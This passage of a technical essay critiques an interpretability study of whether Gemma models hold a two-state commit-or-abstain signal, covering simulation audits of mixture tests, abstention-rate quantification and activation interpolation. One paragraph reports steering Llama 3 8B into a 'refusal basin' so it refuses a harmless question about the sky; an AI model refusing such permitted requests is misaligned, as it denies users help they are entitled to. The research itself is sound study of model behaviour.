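BIC chose two components for 46% of the graded datasets and 69% of the two-state ones. If half of all datasets were two-state, a BIC result favouring two components would raise the probability of two states only from 50% to about 60%. The errors came from six settings with skew or differences between concepts. A BIC difference favouring two components, such as the 348 points for Gemma 4, is therefore weak evidence of two states when the data pool different questions.

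The dip test made no false alarms but missed 97% of the two-state datasets. Van Rooyen ran the same test on simulated brain recordings, where it missed all 200 two-state datasets. In 150 of these, the two states were only about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart when the response was strongest, too close to form separate peaks in the distribution. The test also missed the other 50, although their states were about twice as far apart.

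Differences between concepts never caused a false alarm on the dip test in these simulations, which gives some support to Gemma's significant dip. But that support is limited to the settings van Rooyen chose. The eight-item table shows that a wide enough spread of thresholds can create two real peaks, and so can a mixture of easy and hard questions.

The brain study's two models made nearly all of their errors in the two settings with the largest differences between concepts.

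| Differences between concepts in the graded data | Reported as graded | Reported as two-state | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (six settings) | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds, spread 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds, spread 1 | 975 | 0 | 25 |
| Thresholds, spread 2 | 0 | 651 | 349 |
| Amount of noise, spread 0.5 | 966 | 0 | 34 |
| Amount of noise, spread 1 | 846 | 1 | 153 |
| Amount of noise, spread 2 | 77 | 337 | 586 |

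With the widest spread of thresholds, the comparison wrongly indicated two states in 651 of 1,000 graded datasets and never identified a dataset as graded. Part of the reason can be seen in the eight-item table, where activations have a standard deviation of 3.6 at four clues but only 1.2 at zero or eight clues. Pooled graded items can therefore produce the same peak in variability that Sergent and colleagues took as a sign of two states. The brain study's graded model gives every item the same threshold and can't reproduce that peak, so the two-state model fits better even though it is also wrong.

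Van Rooyen took only the models from the brain study, treated concepts as the independent units when comparing them, and used a different decision rule. The 989 errors therefore don't give an error rate for the brain study, which fitted each listener separately.

Pooling data from different people can also imitate two states. In one set of simulated brain recordings, the responses were graded and their timing and size didn't vary from trial to trial. BIC still selected two components in 90 of 100 datasets, because the 20 simulated listeners had different amounts of background noise. The false alarms disappeared when van Rooyen divided each listener's values by that listener's spread on trials without a sound.

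### Limits of the audit

The audited procedure raised no false alarms, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because all of the graded data came from models that the procedure could fit. Real activations may vary in ways that none of its models describe. For example, the threshold might differ between two texts about the same concept, which van Rooyen notes could make a graded response look two-state.

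The settings were also easy. In every graded dataset, the procedure's interval stayed clear of zero, where its decision would change. When the concepts differed in noise, the graded models had a further advantage because one of them allowed for such differences and none of the two-state models did. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how the procedure performs when the two kinds of model predict almost equally well.

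The intervals were also too narrow, which would matter in such cases. Van Rooyen counted how often an interval contained the average score over all 1,000 datasets for its setting. A good 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time, and van Rooyen required at least 90%. Six of the twelve graded settings fell below 90%, with rates from 21.6% to 89.4%, though two of these shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Narrow intervals did no harm when the scores were far from zero, but nearer zero they could turn an inconclusive result into a false finding of two states. Van Rooyen concludes that the procedure can't support a confirmatory study until the intervals are fixed.

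The audit also simulated the projections directly rather than the activations behind them, so it can't show whether training a probe on the extreme cases (eight clues and none) creates or hides two groups in the cases in between.

No confirmatory data from a real language model exist yet. Van Rooyen has run the procedure on activations from Qwen3.6-27B only as a trial, with 16 concepts at one layer. The procedure classified the response as graded, but van Rooyen doesn't treat this as evidence about the model because the simulations had tested the procedure only with 64 concepts.

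### Designing a study around single items

The most useful change to a study like Kumaran's would be to vary the evidence within each question in small steps, for example by adding hints one at a time. The steps should get smaller near the point where the activation changes fastest, because a steep graded curve can look like a jump if the steps are large. With small enough steps, a graded activation will take values in between, while a two-state one will still skip them.

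Texts with the same number of clues can also differ in how much evidence they provide. Learning that an animal barks narrows down what it is much more than learning that it has four legs. If half of the one-clue texts used a decisive clue and half a weak one, their projections could form two groups even within a single concept. Researchers could measure the strength of each clue beforehand, perhaps with a different model, or use the same clues in the same order throughout.

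A version that takes less work would use only rewordings. By the earlier estimate, about 13% of Gemma 4's projections, or some 260 questions, lie between the two fitted components. Researchers could write 24 slightly reworded versions of each question and record the activations again. If the activation is graded and the rewording has little effect on the evidence, most versions should stay between the components. If it has two states and these questions are close to the boundary, the versions should tend to move towards one component or the other.

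The analysis should then allow questions to differ. A simple graded model for question *i* with evidence level *k* is

activation = *a* + *b* / (1 + *e*^(−κ(*k* − *tᵢ*))) + noise,

with a separate threshold *tᵢ* for each question. The rival two-state model needs the same freedom, or the comparison will favour the graded model for the wrong reason. With only one activation per question, neither model can separate a question's threshold from the noise, however many questions there are. When researchers test the models on held-out data, they should also hold out whole questions and not single trials, so that a model can't learn a question's threshold from its other versions.

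Before looking at the real result, researchers should run the whole analysis on simulated data for which they know the right answer. The number of simulations limits what a clean record can show. If a test makes no false alarms in *R* simulated datasets, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate for that setting is

1 − 0.05^(1/*R*).

This is 3% for 100 datasets and 0.3% for 1,000.

For Gemma, the simulation would need artificial activations with as many entries as the real ones. The activations should carry a graded signal, and the simulated model should abstain whenever that signal passes a threshold that varies by question. Researchers would then train the probe, project the trials, and run the dip test and the mixture comparison exactly as on the real data. Repeating this with artificial two-state activations would show how often the analysis misses a real split.

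## Why a mixture weight is not a behavioural rate

The mixture fit put 15.7% of Gemma 4's projections in the smaller component, and the model abstained on 15.3% of the same questions. These similar percentages don't show that the smaller component consists of the abstentions, though Kumaran relies on the match when describing the signal as near-categorical.

The mixture weight is a parameter of a curve fitted to the projections, while the behavioural rate is calculated by counting the model's replies. Treating one as the other requires three assumptions, any of which can be false even when the two percentages agree: that the components have the shape the fit gives them, that the direction wasn't chosen using the same replies, and that the trials in the smaller group are the ones on which the model abstains.

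### Equal totals from different trials

Suppose a share *w* of the trials belongs to the smaller group. If the model abstains on a fraction *a* of that group and a fraction *b* of the larger one, its overall abstention rate is

*r* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Knowing *w* and *r* leaves one equation with two unknowns, *a* and *b*. With *w* = 15.7%, very different pairs of values give the same rate.

| Abstention rate in the smaller group | Abstention rate in the larger group | Overall rate | Share of abstentions that come from the larger group |
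|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.1% | 15.3% | under 1% |
| 60% | 7% | 15.3% | 39% |
| 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 84% |
| 0% | 18.1% | 15.3% | 100% |

In the second row, group membership is related to abstaining, but nearly 40% of the abstentions come from the other group. In the third row, group membership is unrelated to abstaining.

The rate can also arise without a second group. In the earlier example of a single bell curve of scores, a cut-off 1.02 standard deviations above the mean would give a rate of about 15.3%. A mixture of two identical normal curves describes these scores perfectly, whether the weight of one curve is 15.3% or any other percentage.

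A skewed score can even produce a definite weight that matches the rate. In the earlier lognormal example, a mixture of two normal curves fitted a single skewed group well, with a weight of 25% on the upper curve. If the model abstained whenever that score exceeded 1.31, it would also abstain on 25% of questions, although it would only be comparing a graded score with a cut-off.

### The weight depends on the assumed shape

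A single lognormal component is enough to fit the same data, so under that assumption the weight of the second component falls from 25% to zero. The weight therefore depends on both the data and the assumed shape.

The mixture fitted to Gemma 4 can be divided into two groups in other ways without changing its density anywhere. The smaller group could consist of the whole upper normal curve plus a random tenth of the lower one, which would make its share 15.7% + 8.4%, or 24.1%. Alternatively, a third of the upper curve could be a tail of the larger group, made up of questions on which the model was ready to commit but that projected unusually far along the axis.

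| How the same density is divided | Share of the smaller group |
|---|---|
| Two normal groups | 15.7% |
| A tenth of the lower curve belongs to the smaller group | 24.1% |
| A third of the upper curve belongs to the larger group | 10.5% |

All three rows predict exactly the same histogram, so more questions could not show which is correct. Only the assumption that each group is normally distributed picks out the first row. That assumption may be reasonable, but Kumaran offers no separate evidence for it.

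### How close a match to expect

Both percentages also have sampling error if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. The standard error of a rate *r* measured on *n* questions is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which for Gemma 4 is 0.8 percentage points. The rate on the 2,000 questions themselves has no sampling error, because Gemma always output its most probable token.

The weight is less certain, because the fit also has to estimate the components' means and standard deviations, and some trials could belong to either component. If the two components are normal with equal standard deviations, and have Gemma 4's weights and separation, the standard formula for the precision of a maximum-likelihood fit gives the weight a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval would be roughly 12% to 19%.

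Even if every trial in the smaller component were an abstention and every other trial a commitment, the fitted weight would typically miss the true share by about 1.5 points. A gap of 0.4 points or less, as reported, would occur by chance in about one sample in five, and a gap of 1.5 points would have supported the two-state account about equally well. The uncertainty must be greater for Gemma 3, whose components overlap more, so its gap of 0.9 points is not informative either.

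### How the labels come back as a weight

The direction for the projections came from a probe trained on the commit and abstain labels, and such a probe tends to return the share of labels it was given. Logistic regression shows this exactly. If *y* is 1 for an abstain trial and 0 for a commit trial, and *q* is the probe's probability of abstaining, training minimises

−Σ [ *y* ln *q* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *q*) ]

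plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty normally leaves the offset *b* alone. The slope of the loss with respect to *b* is Σ(*q* − *y*), which must be zero at the minimum. The probabilities for the training trials therefore average exactly 15.3% if 15.3% of the labels say "abstain", even if the activations are pure noise.

The mixture fit used projections rather than probabilities, but a similar thing can happen. If an overfitted probe splits its training trials into two groups, those groups are the same sizes as the two label classes. If a researcher had labelled a random 30% of the questions "abstain", the smaller group could have had a weight of about 30%.

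Held-out projections avoid this problem, but the match in weights still adds less than it seems to. For any projection and any labels, the density of all trials is

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *r*) *f*_commit(*x*) + *r* *f*_abstain(*x*),

because every trial is one or the other. If the two classes happen to be roughly normal and lie far enough apart, a fit of two normal components will find them, and its weights will be close to 1 − *r* and *r*. The match is then a consequence of how well the probe separates the classes, which the AUROC has already measured. It is not a second, independent confirmation.

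### The same activations under a different prompt

Changing the prompt gives the most direct evidence that the mixture weight is not a behavioural rate. Kumaran recorded the activations before any mention of abstaining, so the wording of the later prompt cannot affect the weight, but it does affect the abstention rate. The table compares the standard prompt, which includes cautionary wording, with a neutral prompt that omits it.

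| Model | SimpleQA, cautious prompt | SimpleQA, neutral prompt | MMLU-Pro, cautious prompt | MMLU-Pro, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 46.4% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 34.6% | 73.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.0% | 10.4% | 30.8% | 32.4% |

On SimpleQA, the neutral wording cut GPT-4o's abstention rate by more than half and Gemma 4's by almost four fifths. Alibaba's Qwen abstained slightly more often with that wording.

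Gemma 4 abstained on 306 of the 2,000 questions under the cautious prompt and on about 66 under the neutral one. So on at least 240 questions, it abstained under one prompt and committed under the other, even though its activation after the answer was identical. Gemma 3 did this on at least 434 questions.

Projecting a fixed set of activations onto a fixed direction gives one distribution, and a given fit to that distribution has one weight, which can't equal both 15.3% and 3.3%. Even if all 66 remaining abstentions came from the smaller component, which holds about 314 trials, the model would commit on 79% of the trials in that supposed "abstain" group.

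Training a new probe on the replies to the neutral prompt might give a smaller group of about 3.3%, which would restore the match. If it did, the same activations would have given a 15.7% group with one set of labels and a 3.3% group with another. That would be strong evidence that the weight depends on the labels.

The prompt argument doesn't rule out two internal states. Gemma might be in a doubtful state on 15.7% of questions and abstain in that state only if the prompt urges caution. This possibility fits Kumaran's phrase "commit-readiness" better than it fits the stronger claim that the model has already decided. But the match between the weight and the rate would then depend on the wording of the cautious prompt.

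The two sets of replies could also help to distinguish a graded signal from two states. If the signal is graded and the prompt only moves the cut-off, the 66 questions on which Gemma 4 still abstains should have the highest projections. If behaviour depends only on which of two states the model is in, these questions should be scattered throughout the upper group. A researcher with Kumaran's data could check this without rerunning the model, preferably with held-out projections.

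### What agreement on location and labels adds

A match in weight, location and held-out labels is evidence because few of the counterexamples would produce all three matches. Suppose, as in the second row of the first table, that Gemma 4 abstained on 60% of the smaller group and 7% of the larger one, regardless of where a trial lay within its group. The abstain trials would then have a mean projection about 1.2 pooled standard deviations below the smaller component's mean. Kumaran reports a difference of at most 0.02, which rules this case out for the projected trials.

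But the locations are informative about the labels only if the projections are held out, and the reported means raise doubts about whether they are. For a given set of projections, the distance between the mean commit and abstain projections is largest when every abstain trial lies above every commit trial. The table compares this maximum with the reported distance and with the distance expected from the held-out AUROC. The calculations assume that the two components have equal standard deviations and, for the last row, that the classes are normally distributed with equal spreads.

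| Distance between the mean commit and abstain projections, in pooled standard deviations | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 3.06 | 2.51 |
| Largest possible with the reported shares | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| Expected from the held-out AUROC | 2.6 | 2.3 |

In both models, the reported distance is larger than the AUROC implies. In Gemma 3 it is at the maximum (the slight excess could come from rounding or an imperfect fit), so the projections must sort the two kinds of trial almost perfectly, but the held-out AUROC of 0.95 means that they sort new trials less well. Most likely, the projected trials helped to train the direction. The class means suggest this, although the separation between Gemma 3's fitted components did not. The correctness probe's weak separation of right and wrong answers is still evidence against this explanation.

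The most direct check is a confusion table, which counts how often each kind of trial falls on each side of a cut-off. For Gemma 4, a natural cut-off is the point where a trial is equally likely to belong to either component. If behaviour follows the fitted components, this cut-off should catch about 84% of abstentions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would do worse even at its best cut-off, again assuming normally distributed classes with equal spreads.

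| | Abstentions above the cut-off, of 306 | Commitments above the cut-off, of 1,694 |
|---|---|---|
| If behaviour follows the fitted components | about 256 | about 32 |
| As the held-out AUROC implies | about 192 | about 51 |

In the second row, more than a third of the abstentions fall on the "commit" side. Kumaran doesn't report a confusion table, but the saved held-out probabilities would be enough to produce one.

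### Estimating a rate from scores

A researcher can count the replies to find out how often Gemma abstained on these 2,000 questions, without using activations. Scores are useful when a researcher has activations for many inputs but has observed the behaviour on only some of them. *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) introduced the term "quantification" for estimating the share of a class in such a batch.

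Estimating the share of positives among new inputs is trivial if they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that the natural estimate is then the share of positives among the labelled examples. The problem is harder when the share may have changed.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that counting the trials above a cut-off gives a biased rate, because the classifier's missed positives and false alarms rarely cancel out. With the counts implied by Gemma 4's AUROC, 243 trials lie above the cut-off, which gives a rate of 12.2% instead of 15.3%.

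The adjusted count corrects for these errors. Let *t* be the true-positive rate (the share of abstentions above the cut-off) and *u* the false-positive rate (the share of commitments above it). If the true abstention rate is *r*, the observed share above the cut-off is

*c* = *tr* + *u*(1 − *r*),

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*c* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*).

For Gemma 4, *t* is 192/306, or 62.7%, and *u* is 51/1,694, or 3.0%. If a new batch of 2,000 questions has a true abstention rate of 30%, about 20.9% of its trials will lie above the cut-off. A plain count would therefore be nine percentage points too low. The adjusted count gives (20.9 − 3.0) / (62.7 − 3.0), or 30%.

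This correction makes the estimate noisier, because dividing by *t* − *u* magnifies every error. In the example, the standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the plain count. About half of its variance comes from the new batch, and most of the rest comes from uncertainty in *t*, which was estimated from only 306 abstentions. If the classifier is poor, *t* and *u* are nearly equal, and small errors can change the estimate greatly. The estimate can even be negative, as happens here if fewer than 3.0% of trials lie above the cut-off. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes a remedy called Median Sweep, which computes the adjusted count at many cut-offs and takes the median. A more accurate classifier also reduces the noise, and *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) studies how much the classifier's accuracy affects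 the estimate's precision.

The rates *t* and *u* must come from held-out trials. Training trials make the classifier look better than it is, so the correction will be too small.

### Correcting the probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves instead of a cut-off. A classifier's probability depends partly on how common the class was in training. If the share of abstentions was *r*₀ in training and is *r* in the new batch, the corrected probability for a trial with original probability *q* is

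*q*′ = (*r*/*r*₀)*q* / [ (*r*/*r*₀)*q* + ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*₀))(1 − *q*) ].

A trial that scores 50% when abstentions make up 15.3% of the data should score about 70% when they make up 30%.

The new share *r* is usually unknown, so Saerens and colleagues estimate it with EM, the procedure used earlier to fit mixtures. They start with the training share, correct every probability, use the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate of *r*, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. Unlike the fit to Gemma's projections, this method doesn't assume that the classes are normally distributed, because the relationship between scores and classes is already known from the labelled data.

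Suppose half of the training trials were abstentions. In a new batch, 40% of trials score 0.8 and 60% score 0.1, so the average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. Correcting the probabilities for an abstention share of 38% and averaging again gives 32%. The next round gives 29%, and the estimate settles at 25%.

The adjusted count gives the same estimate. For these probabilities to be right in training, 32/35 of the abstentions and 8/35 of the commitments must have scored 0.8. Since 40% of the new batch scored 0.8, the estimated share of abstentions is (0.4 − 8/35) / (32/35 − 8/35) = 25%.

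Saerens and colleagues tested both corrections on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 examples with different class shares. With two classes, their "confusion matrix" method is the same as the adjusted count. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share | Adjusted count | EM |
|---|---|---|
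| 10% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| 30% | 34.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| 70% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 85.6% |

EM did better, but both methods gave estimates skewed towards 50%, the share in training. The adjusted count was probably off partly because the team measured the network's error rates on the data the network was trained on. At a true share of 10%, an estimate of 14.7% is off by almost half of the true value. A mismatch between a weight and a rate may therefore come from the estimator rather than the model under study.

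### When the corrections fail

The adjusted count and EM both assume that only the class shares change, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. González and colleagues call this prior probability shift and warn that the assumption is hard to verify in practice. EM also works under a slightly weaker assumption, because it uses only the ratio of the two class densities at each score. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) includes tests on data where only that ratio is preserved.

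Whether the assumption holds for new questions depends on whether the signal is graded. If Gemma has two states that determine its reply, harder questions may put it in the doubtful state more often without changing the signal's distribution in either state. The adjusted count would then work. If the signal is graded, harder questions may shift its whole distribution towards the cut-off. The chance of abstaining at each value of the signal stays the same, but the distributions within the two classes change. This is a form of covariate shift, and according to González and colleagues, the average of well-calibrated probabilities is then the better estimate, provided the labelled data covered the new range of scores.

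Suppose a graded signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model abstains when the signal is above 1, which happens on 15.9% of trials. Every abstention and 17.8% of the commitments lie above a researcher's cut-off of 0.5. On harder questions, where the signal's mean is 0.5, the true abstention rate is 30.9%, and half of the trials lie above the researcher's cut-off. The adjusted count gives (50 − 17.8) / (100 − 17.8), or 39%. Averaging the true chance of abstaining at each signal value would give the correct 30.9%. In the EM example, however, averaging was the method that failed, giving 38% instead of 25%. González and colleagues found no method that worked for every type of shift they simulated.

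All of these methods fail under a new abstention prompt when the scores come from activations recorded before it. The scores are the same under both prompts, so the adjusted count, EM and the average probability all return the old rate. A researcher who calibrated them on Gemma 4's replies to the cautious prompt would estimate about 15.3% for the neutral prompt, where the true rate is 3.3%. The test that Saerens and colleagues propose for a changed class share would not detect the change either, because it depends on a change in the scores.

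The adjusted count and EM both assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, which must also be false here. If it were true, the fall in the share of abstentions from 15.3% to 3.3% would have changed the overall distribution of scores. The overall distribution didn't change, so the distribution within at least one class must have. This means the relation between the activation and the reply changed, which González and colleagues call concept shift.

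Researchers therefore need some replies to the new prompt. If they ran it on 200 randomly chosen questions and counted the abstentions, they could estimate a rate of 3.3% with a standard error of about 1.3 points. They could also record scores at the end of the new prompt, where the activations can reflect its wording, but they would have to remeasure the true-positive and false-positive rates at that position.

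## Moving an activation between two suspected states

Two groups in a histogram may have few activations between them only because the dataset lacked questions that produce intermediate activations. An interpolation test constructs the missing activations. A researcher blends the activations from two inputs in small steps, runs the rest of the network on each blend, and checks whether later layers change smoothly or jump. Kumaran's steering experiment also altered activations, but only at a single strength, so it can't show whether the response is smooth or abrupt.

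### Plateaus and boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's most probable next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the last token after the first layer. Call these activations *A* and *B*.
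2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace *A* with the blend *A* + α(*B* − *A*), where α is between 0 and 1.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record the activation *F*(α) after the last layer.
4. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

The relative distance is

|*F*(α) − *F*(0)| / |*F*(1) − *F*(0)|,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. It starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the later layers responded in proportion to the blend, the curve would be a straight line. A plateau is a range of α over which the curve stays nearly flat, and a boundary is a narrow range between two plateaus where it rises steeply.

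For this pair of prompts, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, had a plateau at each end and a sharp rise between them. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues call the parts of activation space where the output hardly changes "stable regions".

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The boundaries were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so training must create the plateaus. This larger test has a weakness, because the earlier tokens of the two prompts also differed. At α = 1, the last token had the activation from one prompt while the tokens before it still came from the other, a combination that no ordinary input produces.

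These results make a jump much weaker evidence of a discrete decision, because the model also jumps between "very" and "in", which are not rival decisions. If blending a question on which Gemma commits with one on which it abstains also produced a jump, any difference between the two questions could be the cause. Researchers would need to compare this blend with blends of two questions on which the model commits.

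It is also unclear whether Gemma has plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but mention "a notable exception of Gemma" without giving details. They wrote this before Google released Gemma 3 and 4, so it may not apply to the models Kumaran studied.

### How layers sharpen a boundary

The sharpness of a boundary depends largely on the number of layers between the blend and the recording. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model with 36 layers, each additional layer flattens the plateaus and steepens the rise between them. Blending at an earlier layer while always recording at the last one has the same effect. For a fixed number of layers in between, early layers sharpen the boundary more than late ones.

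Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In GPT-2 Large, fixing the MLP outputs at their average over all the blends removes the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs has little effect. Finlayson and colleagues also conclude, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, that the MLPs are mainly responsible.

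Layers that each respond gradually to their input can together produce an abrupt jump. In a toy example, each layer of a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and returns 3*x*² − 2*x*³, a mild S-shaped curve.

| Blend | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
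| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.995 | above 0.999 |

At the midpoint, each layer multiplies the slope by 1.5, so the slope after eight layers is 1.5⁸, or about 26. Nearly every blend ends up close to 0 or 1 after eight layers, even though no single layer makes a discrete decision.

A jump therefore arises in the layers between the blend and the recording, and the activations at the blended layer may still be graded. Blending activations at layer 38 of Gemma 4 and recording the output would show how later layers use the signal that Kumaran found there. To learn whether that signal itself has two states, researchers would have to blend at an early layer, or in the input, and record at layer 38.

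### Do MLP neurons act as switches?

Because the MLPs do most of the sharpening, their neurons might behave like switches. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function that returns almost zero for strongly negative sums and almost the sum itself for strongly positive ones. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) looked for on-off behaviour in GPT-2 Small, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

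In the last layer, Balogh found seven neurons that were active on most of the tokens that the MLP processed almost linearly. An eighth neuron, N2123, fired on 0.5% of tokens when all seven were active and on 94.7% when none were. Balogh calls this "binary routing of continuous signals", meaning that an on-off pattern determines whether a token needs nonlinear processing and continuous values determine how much.

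Balogh also trained a classifier on an overlapping set of eight neurons to predict whether a token would be in the quarter that got the most nonlinear processing. It was right 79.2% of the time when given only whether each neuron was on or off, and 78.8% when given their exact values. Balogh concludes that the on-off pattern loses essentially no information about the routing. But always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so both versions were weak predictors and their similar accuracy is little evidence for this. Exact values were better for predicting the size of the MLP's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for on-off values.

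The effect on the model's predictions was graded too. Balogh removed the last MLP and measured how much perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token.

| Active neurons, of the seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | 43% | 33% | 32% | 27% | 19% | 18% | 15% | 10% |

Zeroing N2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron indicates which kind of token the MLP is processing but doesn't control the processing. Balogh didn't find the same clean pattern in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large still has plateaus, so the plateaus don't seem to depend on a single neuron of this kind.

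### Blending two country names

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to the input itself. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the activation at the blended token throughout Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number the layers from 0 to 100, which can be read as percentages of the model's depth.

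For each sentence and layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for one country, *h*₀, to its value for the other, *h*₁. Van Rooyen calls this the decoded share. For an activation *h*, it is

*s* = (*h* − *h*₀)·(*h*₁ − *h*₀) / |*h*₁ − *h*₀|².

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues measured the transition width, the change in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90%. A proportional response would have a width of 0.8. The measured width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42.

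A jump as the blend changes is better evidence of a discrete response than a histogram of pooled questions, because the sentence stays the same and differences in topic can't cause the jump. The researchers also computed the direction from only the two unblended inputs, so they couldn't have fitted it to create a gap among the blends.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for two peaks. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the average response was most ambiguous and plotted the shares from all sentences. In early layers, the shares were concentrated near 0.5. About halfway through the model, most shares within the J-space (the directions tied to words the model is ready to output) were near 0 or 1. In the rest of the activation, many shares were still near 0.5 at that point, and they split into two groups somewhat later in the model.

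These peaks add little to the individual curves, because different sentences can switch at different values of α. The earlier rule for graded items shows how small the differences can be. A logistic curve with steepness κ has a transition width of *W* = 4.39/κ. If the thresholds are normally distributed around the chosen α with standard deviation τ, two peaks appear when κτ > 1.41, which is the same as

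τ > 0.32 *W*.

If the transition width is 0.2, a standard deviation of only 0.064 in the thresholds would be enough to produce two peaks. In the early layers, where the response is proportional, even much larger differences would leave a single peak. The two peaks could therefore emerge with depth simply because each sentence's curve gets steeper.

### Smooth responses that look like jumps

The choice of output can create plateaus. Suppose that, as α goes from 0 to 1, the log-odds of abstaining, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), rise in a straight line from −6 to 6. The logistic function flattens both ends, as it does with a probe's scores, so the probability of abstaining is 4.7% at α = 0.25 and 95.3% at α = 0.75. Generated text is even more misleading, because a model that always outputs its most probable token will change its answer abruptly however smoothly the probabilities change.

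The width of even a real boundary has to be compared with the spread of ordinary activations. Gemma 4's response might change midway as its activations are moved from the mean of the commit component to the mean of the abstain component. If both components are normal with equal standard deviations, a transition spanning 10% of that distance would contain about 4% of Kumaran's trials (76 of 2,000), and one spanning 50% would contain about 21%. In the second case, a plot of the response might still show two plateaus, even though a fifth of the questions would leave the model between them. An interpolation test alone can't reveal this, so the histogram is still needed.

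### Activations that no input produces

A blend of two activations may be unlike anything the network computes from real text. For example, the midpoint between two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either of them. Finlayson and colleagues avoided this change in length by moving activations around circles centred on zero. At each angle, they measured how fast the activation a few layers later changed. This speed is low on a plateau and peaks at a boundary.

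In experiments on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, randomly paired natural activations had a speed barrier between them, but paired synthetic activations did not. The synthetic activations were made by shuffling entries among natural activations or by drawing from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The height of the barrier separated natural from synthetic pairs with AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.996, so later layers don't produce a jump between every pair of points. But because the natural pairs were random, a barrier between two activations isn't evidence that they represent opposite decisions.

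The same study gives a reason for caution with blends. Natural activations usually get longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrink at first and then start to grow at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the network moves unusual activations towards regions that real text produces. The network might similarly move a blend halfway between two natural activations towards one of them. The jump would then reflect this correction, which might never happen with a real question.

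*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) discusses other explanations for plateaus. The plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the network learned in training. Or natural activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and the network might move slightly disturbed activations back to that surface. Neither explanation requires two states for a particular decision.

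Changes in behaviour help connect the regions to decisions. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens also fell in that basin. Since the request was harmless, the basin in this example corresponded to the response rather than the request. Comparing harmful and harmless requests couldn't have established this.

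Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese, using two methods. The first added a vector of fixed strength, tuned in advance. The second chose a strength for each activation so that it landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the second method raised the share of Chinese outputs from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share in other scripts from 8.2% to 6.6%. As an upper bound, they also chose the strength for each activation that best avoided outputs in other scripts, which gave 82.4% and 3.9%. The results suggest that the basins help to predict behaviour. But some of the second method's advantage could come from adjusting the strength to each activation, and the upper bound doesn't separate this effect from that of using the basins.

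### Measuring the response question by question

An experiment on Gemma could combine the histogram with an interpolation test. The test would move each question's activation along the decision direction in small steps and measure how the model's tendency to abstain changes.

Let *w* be a decision direction of length one, trained on other questions. To give an activation *x* the projection *t* without changing anything at right angles to *w*, replace it with

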